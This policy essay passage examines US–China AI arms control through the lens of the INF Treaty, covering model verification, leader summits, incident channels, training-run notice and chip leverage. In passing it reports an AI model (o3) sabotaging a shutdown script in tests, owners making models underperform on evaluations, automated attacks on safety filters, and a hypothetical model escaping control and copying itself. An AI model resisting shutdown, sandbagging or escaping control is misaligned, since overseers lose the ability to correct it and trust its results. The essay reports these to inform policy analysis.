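*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a three-step procedure. The developer and the auditor first load the model, the test questions and the testing program into a protected area of a computer. The program then runs the tests there. Finally, the hardware signs the results and the auditor publishes them in a public register, where users can check that the model they are talking to is the one that took the test. The developer never hands over the weights, and the auditor never shows the developer the questions, because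 a developer who saw them could train the model to answer them.

This has the same weakness as other attestation, since everyone has to trust the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs instead let a company prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. These proofs have been many orders of magnitude slower to produce than the answers themselves. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for existing systems and proposes a lighter kind of proof. Researchers at the May workshop thought that real-time proofs for the most advanced models could become practical in the coming years.

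Checking which model is running is probably the most advanced part of AI verification, because companies want it for their own reasons. A developer needs to know that no employee or hacker has replaced its model, and cloud customers want to know they are getting the model they pay for. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a prototype that checks whether its answers to customers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic is checking its own systems, and a rival government would want equipment it trusted, but it could build on the same methods.

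### Why a test score proves less than a measurement

Even if all of this worked, and the United States and China each knew exactly which model the other had tested and what it scored, they would still have to decide what the score meant. A score depends on the questions, the instructions and tools the model was given, and how hard the testers tried, whereas the second stage of an SS-25 was the same length whoever measured it.

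Anthropic's experience shows that the same safeguards can look weaker when a better tester attacks them. The company had paid outside experts to look for ways past the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then built an automated system to attack the same filters and compared the two on 24 combinations of question and filter. The automated system matched the best human attempt on one combination and beat it on the other 23, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months.

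The owner of a model may also want it to do badly in tests. A government that had promised not to build a model with a certain ability would have no reason to help testers bring that ability out. The same problem arose with Russia's account of the 9M729, since one short flight could not show how far the missile could fly. Even a result obtained honestly can go out of date, because the owner can train the model further or connect it to new tools.

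The INF negotiators avoided part of this problem by judging new ballistic missiles on their test flights, which the other side could observe. Limits on training computation similarly replace a question about what a model might do with a number that inspectors might be able to check. The number is a poor substitute, because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same computation. Baker and colleagues also stress that verifying a technical rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer.

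Scher and Thiergart expected that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even with perfect security, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can, much as one photograph of an SS-20 after 1991 would have been evidence of a breach. A failed attempt is less conclusive, because other testers may later succeed.

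## Talks between leaders on AI

The engineers who design these checks have no agreement to apply them to. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but did not agree to limit chips, training runs or models.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Trump wrote on social media before they met that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he still opposed new restrictions. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

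The White House published the results late on Friday night. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), listed the same two items. The leaders also extended their trade war truce until 10 January 2027 and promised a memorandum on preventing military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

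On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the summit, said the two governments would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

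Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person's involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include that pledge, but it reports that Xi called for better communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so the two are compatible, but a promise that appears in only one is a weak basis to build on. Neither account mentions a separate November session of the AI dialogue.

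Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The main topics are tariffs and the trade truce.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He set out the contents on 30 November, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

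1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham mainly feared that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He had asked Britain's AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

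None of the four guardrails sets a limit that a government could break. The third comes closest to verification, but the experts would check companies, whereas INF inspectors checked another state. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain plans to seek the international agreement before passing its own AI law. Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept rules that British law does not yet impose. The compact could still be useful if it gives governments agreed definitions of terms like "incident", which Washington and Beijing have not defined.

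### Could Trump and Xi go further than their officials?

Trump probably has the authority to make decisions his own officials don't expect. When reporters asked Bessent about his differences with the commerce secretary over chip exports, he said they were all committed to following Trump's instructions. Trump also greatly values his relationship with Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge," he told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

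But at Reykjavik the leaders mostly chose among terms that officials had already worked out. Trump and Xi have far less to choose from. A non-profit wrote the most detailed draft treaty on training limits, and in public the two have discussed principles rather than numbers. Gorbachev could also hand Reagan a sheet listing both countries' forces. Nobody could write one for AI chips today, since in the best public count only 15 per cent of them have been traced to a particular building.

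An AI agreement would also need one side to make the larger concessions. Gorbachev's offer was hard to dismiss because he gave up many more missiles than Reagan did. Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to accept boundaries, but China is behind in the most advanced models and would lose less by accepting them, so a comparable offer would have to come from Washington.

Oppenheimer and Ruiz, writing about nuclear weapons, argue that breakthroughs become possible only when a leader risks meeting without a guarantee of success. Such meetings may be necessary, but they are plainly not enough, since Trump and Xi have met three times this year without a breakthrough. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, put more weight on the working groups that came out of the September summit, because they could make stability between the two countries more durable. The history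 of the INF terms supports him. For a future summit to settle anything about AI, officials will probably have to spend months or years preparing it.

### What they could agree on separately

The INF missiles suited a separate treaty because both sides could count them, neither side's survival depended on them, and scrapping them made sense whatever happened to SDI. Five possible agreements come up in AI diplomacy or in proposals for it.

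| Possible agreement | What each government would give up | What the other could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Some secrecy about failures | Very little, since silence may mean that nothing happened |
| Shared testing methods | Some know-how | Whether the methods work |
| A human decision before major military operations | Some speed | Almost nothing |
| Lists of large data centres | The location and size of each site | Most of the list, using satellites, power records and visits |
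| Advance notice of large training runs | Surprise | Part of it, using chip counts, records and power readings |

Incident alerts are the furthest along. They resemble the messages that Washington and Moscow sent through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but the INF Treaty specified what each message had to contain and when it was due. The AI channel has no such list, and two cases show why it needs one. If a model escaped its developers' control and began copying itself across the internet, both governments would want to know. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes a different kind of incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Beijing would not report its own spies, and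 Washington might not want to reveal what it knew about them, so the channel will work best for accidents.

Companies will usually discover an accident first, so each government also needs a domestic rule requiring them to report it. The second guardrail of the Manchester Compact calls for roughly this. A British bill would set a narrower rule, requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

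The military pledge is easy to separate from the rest, and Bessent stressed that it had nothing to do with competition. It is also nearly impossible to check, because the same weapon can run with or without a person approving each strike, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

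Advance notice of training runs would be more ambitious. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every run above a set size and ban undeclared ones. Companies would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip counts and ask for access if they did not match. Both countries could still build whatever they liked. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but thinks it could still make surprises less damaging.

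Daley also explains when a government would refuse. Notice appeals to a country that expects its lead to be temporary, because its rival will find out soon enough and may respond with an expensive emergency effort. It does not appeal to a country that expects a lead to become permanent. The argument amounts to a rough inequality, in which hiding a run pays if

chance that the lead becomes permanent × value of a permanent lead > cost of the emergency race after discovery

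If a permanent lead were worth ten times the cost of the race, hiding a training run would be worthwhile once the chance of gaining that lead rose above 10 per cent. If it were worth a hundred times the cost, a chance of just over 1 per cent would be enough. Governments that expect AI to be decisive therefore have the most to fear from a rival's secret run and the strongest temptation to hide their own, whereas nobody thought a few hidden SS-20s would win the Cold War.

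Of the five, listing large data centres looks most like counting the INF missiles. The sites can be counted, satellites can already find most of the biggest, and a list would be useful even if governments never agreed on a limit. But some sites serve armies and intelligence agencies as well as ordinary customers. The two governments could start with commercial sites and negotiate over the rest later, though each would suspect the other of moving its most sensitive work to unlisted sites.

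### What could play SDI's part

The most likely equivalent of SDI is AI that does AI research and so helps build its own successors. As with SDI in 1986, its eventual value can only be guessed, and a leader who expects it to succeed will not want to give it up. Trump's wish to keep AI "exactly where it is" suggests this reluctance, while Burnham considers the same capability a tipping point that governments should prevent.

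A ban on the kind of AI research Burnham fears would raise the same problem of definition that the word "laboratory" did at Reykjavik. An engineer may use AI to write part of a program. A company may let AI run its experiments, then let it choose which ones to run, then let it design and train the next model with a person approving the result. No obvious line separates ordinary research from the kind Burnham fears, and all of this work happens inside closed buildings.

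The subject of the talks has no settled name. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua still writes "artificial intelligence". MIRI's draft treaty reserves the word for AI far smarter than people, so a promise to keep "super intelligence" under human control could cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on the definition. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, without going into a definition. BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned the "minimum guardrails" in BigGo's headline.

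After Reykjavik, the Soviet leaders moved towards a limit on tests in space, which both countries could observe. The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on large training runs. Daley defends this as a near-term measure because a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he warns that it will not work forever, since models can gain abilities without new training by reasoning for longer when they answer. AI systems doing research would mostly be answering requests, so a limit on training would miss much of their work.

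The dispute over SDI faded mainly because Soviet engineers found cheap ways to defeat a shield. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the best answer to an advanced AI is a better one. If so, there would be no cheap answer, and a similar dispute over AI could last. But their account of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, suggests otherwise. They think it almost certainly trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on the output of Western models. Within weeks, companies from Nvidia to Huawei had built R1 into their products. If a rival can copy an advance that quickly, being first is worth less, and the leading country loses less by accepting limits.

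AI differs from SDI in two other ways, one that makes a limit harder to accept and one that makes it easier. Reagan was defending a system that did not exist, while AI companies already sell tools that speed up research, so a limit would cost them business at once. Nobody feared that a missile shield would escape American control, but a government that takes Burnham's warning seriously has reason to restrain its own laboratories even if it distrusts every foreign promise.

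### Chips, tariffs and leverage

Gorbachev openly tied the INF missiles to SDI. Nobody has tied AI safety to trade in that way, but China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before the September summit (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). China also objects to American controls on chip exports.

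The link could help because Washington controls advanced chips that Beijing wants. It might, for instance, license more of them if they reported their location and China opened the data centres that held them to inspectors. Such a trade carries a risk similar to the one Arbatov described at Reykjavik. The United States could not take the chips back if China later shut the inspectors out, and every chip sold would add to the number inspectors had to track.

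The link between trade and the AI talks could also block progress. The truce expires on 10 January, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the only regular talks on AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group in Washington, told Ng that the two governments might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. That may be good advice on trade, but the incident channel probably does not need to wait for a farm deal. On 16 November the American Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Three days later Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. The channel has so far survived a dispute over chips, which suggests the link is loose enough to keep.

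Chip controls are also the closest equivalent to the pressure NATO created with its missiles in 1983, but NATO offered from the start to bargain its missiles away. American officials present the controls as a way to stay ahead, and Dodge and Hochberg want them extended to cloud services, software and skilled people. If Washington will not trade the controls, it cannot use them to win concessions from Beijing.

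The export controls are also losing value as leverage. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over the chip industry has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, the lower figure means about a quarter of the leverage would be gone in two years. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they may buy under licence, because China was building its own chips. He thought China was still many years behind, though. A government that meant to trade the controls for limits on AI would do better to offer soon.

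The balance of strength is also different. In 1981 the Soviet Union had the missiles and NATO had only plans for some. The United States is ahead in AI, so it is closer to the Soviet position. Moscow eventually destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington, largely because it feared the Pershing II. For Washington to make a similar concession on AI, something would have to frighten it as much. Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and Burnham said that AI had probably assisted a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. But Beijing could not remove either danger the way NATO could withdraw a missile, because criminals will keep using any model whose weights are already public.

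### The case against an agreement

Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research group in the United States, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue that the whole idea rests on a mistake about what AI is. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number. AI is a general-purpose technology, and one model can write a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". What countries compete over is chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that none of these suits inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.)

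Dodge and Hochberg are right that no inspector can count uses of AI. But the proposals that resemble the INF Treaty would count chips and large training runs, and chips come from a small number of factories. Dodge and Hochberg themselves favour export controls, which work only if officials can follow chips from the factory to the customer. They concede that officials do this badly. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over allegedly hiding the true destination of servers, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Inspectors with legal access to data centres would see more than customs officers without it.

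A better version of the objection is that scrapping an SS-20, which had one purpose, harmed no one's economy, while a cap on chips would also limit medicine, engineering and anything else that runs on them. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same vat can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places large AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to recognise but commercial, scientific and military users may share them. On that view, how much a limit affects users depends on where it is set. A ban on the very largest runs would leave most users alone, but a ban at MIRI's threshold would not.

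Dodge and Hochberg's second argument is that only one side would comply, because courts would make American companies obey while the Chinese Communist Party would see that Chinese companies did not. They add that China favours limits partly because it is behind. Their evidence includes Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet record on arms control. That record includes the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Russia later added the 9M729 missile. But American intelligence found both, and Moscow did destroy its INF missiles. The response to violations failed in the 1930s and again after 2014. Daley wants governments to agree on penalties in advance, starting with extra inspections and rising to a suspension of market access. That would improve on the INF Treaty, which offered little between complaining and leaving, although a government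 could still decide not to use the penalties.

Dodge and Hochberg instead recommend denying China the technology and going "as quickly as possible". This approach needs nobody's consent, but it does nothing about accidents, and a country that develops AI systems faster than its rival also encounters their faults sooner. As evidence that accidents are a real danger, Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

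This is probably where the two camps disagree. People who mainly fear a Chinese lead may reasonably doubt that a treaty protects the United States better than staying ahead does, while those who mainly fear losing control of the systems would see little protection in an American lead.

### How much doubt to accept

Dodge and Hochberg also say it is impossible to see enough of a rival's AI work to verify an agreement. But large data centres would be fairly easy to check, though small hidden clusters would be very hard. Whether such checks are enough depends on how much cheating a government can accept. Daley treats this as a political judgement, like the inspection numbers of 1963.

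Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification. She argues that instruments have detection limits and measurable false alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and they can use real uncertainty for their own purposes. For example, an underground nuclear test makes a weaker seismic signal if it takes place in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a full test ban had reason to stress how much a cheater could hide this way, and supporters had reason to stress how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

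Negotiators over AI would face the same choices. They would have to decide how large a secret training run the system must catch, how quickly and with what probability, and what to do when better methods made the threshold obsolete. Daley expects some opponents to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nothing can be verified. Supporters could make the opposite error by calling a system adequate because it is the one they can get.

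He also describes a trap in which improvements make agreement harder. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic critics on the other side cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government fear spying more. AI makes the trap worse because analysts can draw conclusions from harmless-looking data. For example, a series of simple reports that a chip has followed the rules might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them and analyse them with better tools years later.

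As a partial remedy, Daley proposes that the two countries test monitoring equipment together before either takes a position on it. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for monitoring nuclear tests, and governments later used its work in the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning such tests. That process took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI, so he suggests short trials that could begin without a formal agreement. The Super Intelligence Dialogue might host them, since its members have already said they will compare ways of testing models.

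### What was easier in 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev could settle the INF question between themselves, and their allies mostly had to be persuaded afterwards. An AI agreement would need to include the countries that make the chips and host the data centres. Oppenheimer and Ruiz describe how a third party has made nuclear talks harder, because Washington, Moscow and Beijing can each cite the others as a reason to wait. Burnham's plan would include the whole G20.

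The American and Soviet governments also owned the missiles they were negotiating over, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask how fast AI was advancing, and he planned to call OpenAI's next. Dodge and Hochberg note that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, a capability they believe no state could match. A president can order an army to destroy its missiles, but he would need laws to limit what companies build, and the companies would lobby against them.

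Finally, the missiles barely changed during the negotiations. The SS-20 that Gorbachev gave up in 1987 was much the same weapon that had alarmed Europe ten years earlier, so the terms did not go out of date in the fourteen months between Reykjavik and the signing in Washington. If the computation needed to train an AI model of a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a threshold agreed at a summit would be 3.6 times too high after fourteen months and more than 700 times too high after six years, the length of the INF talks.
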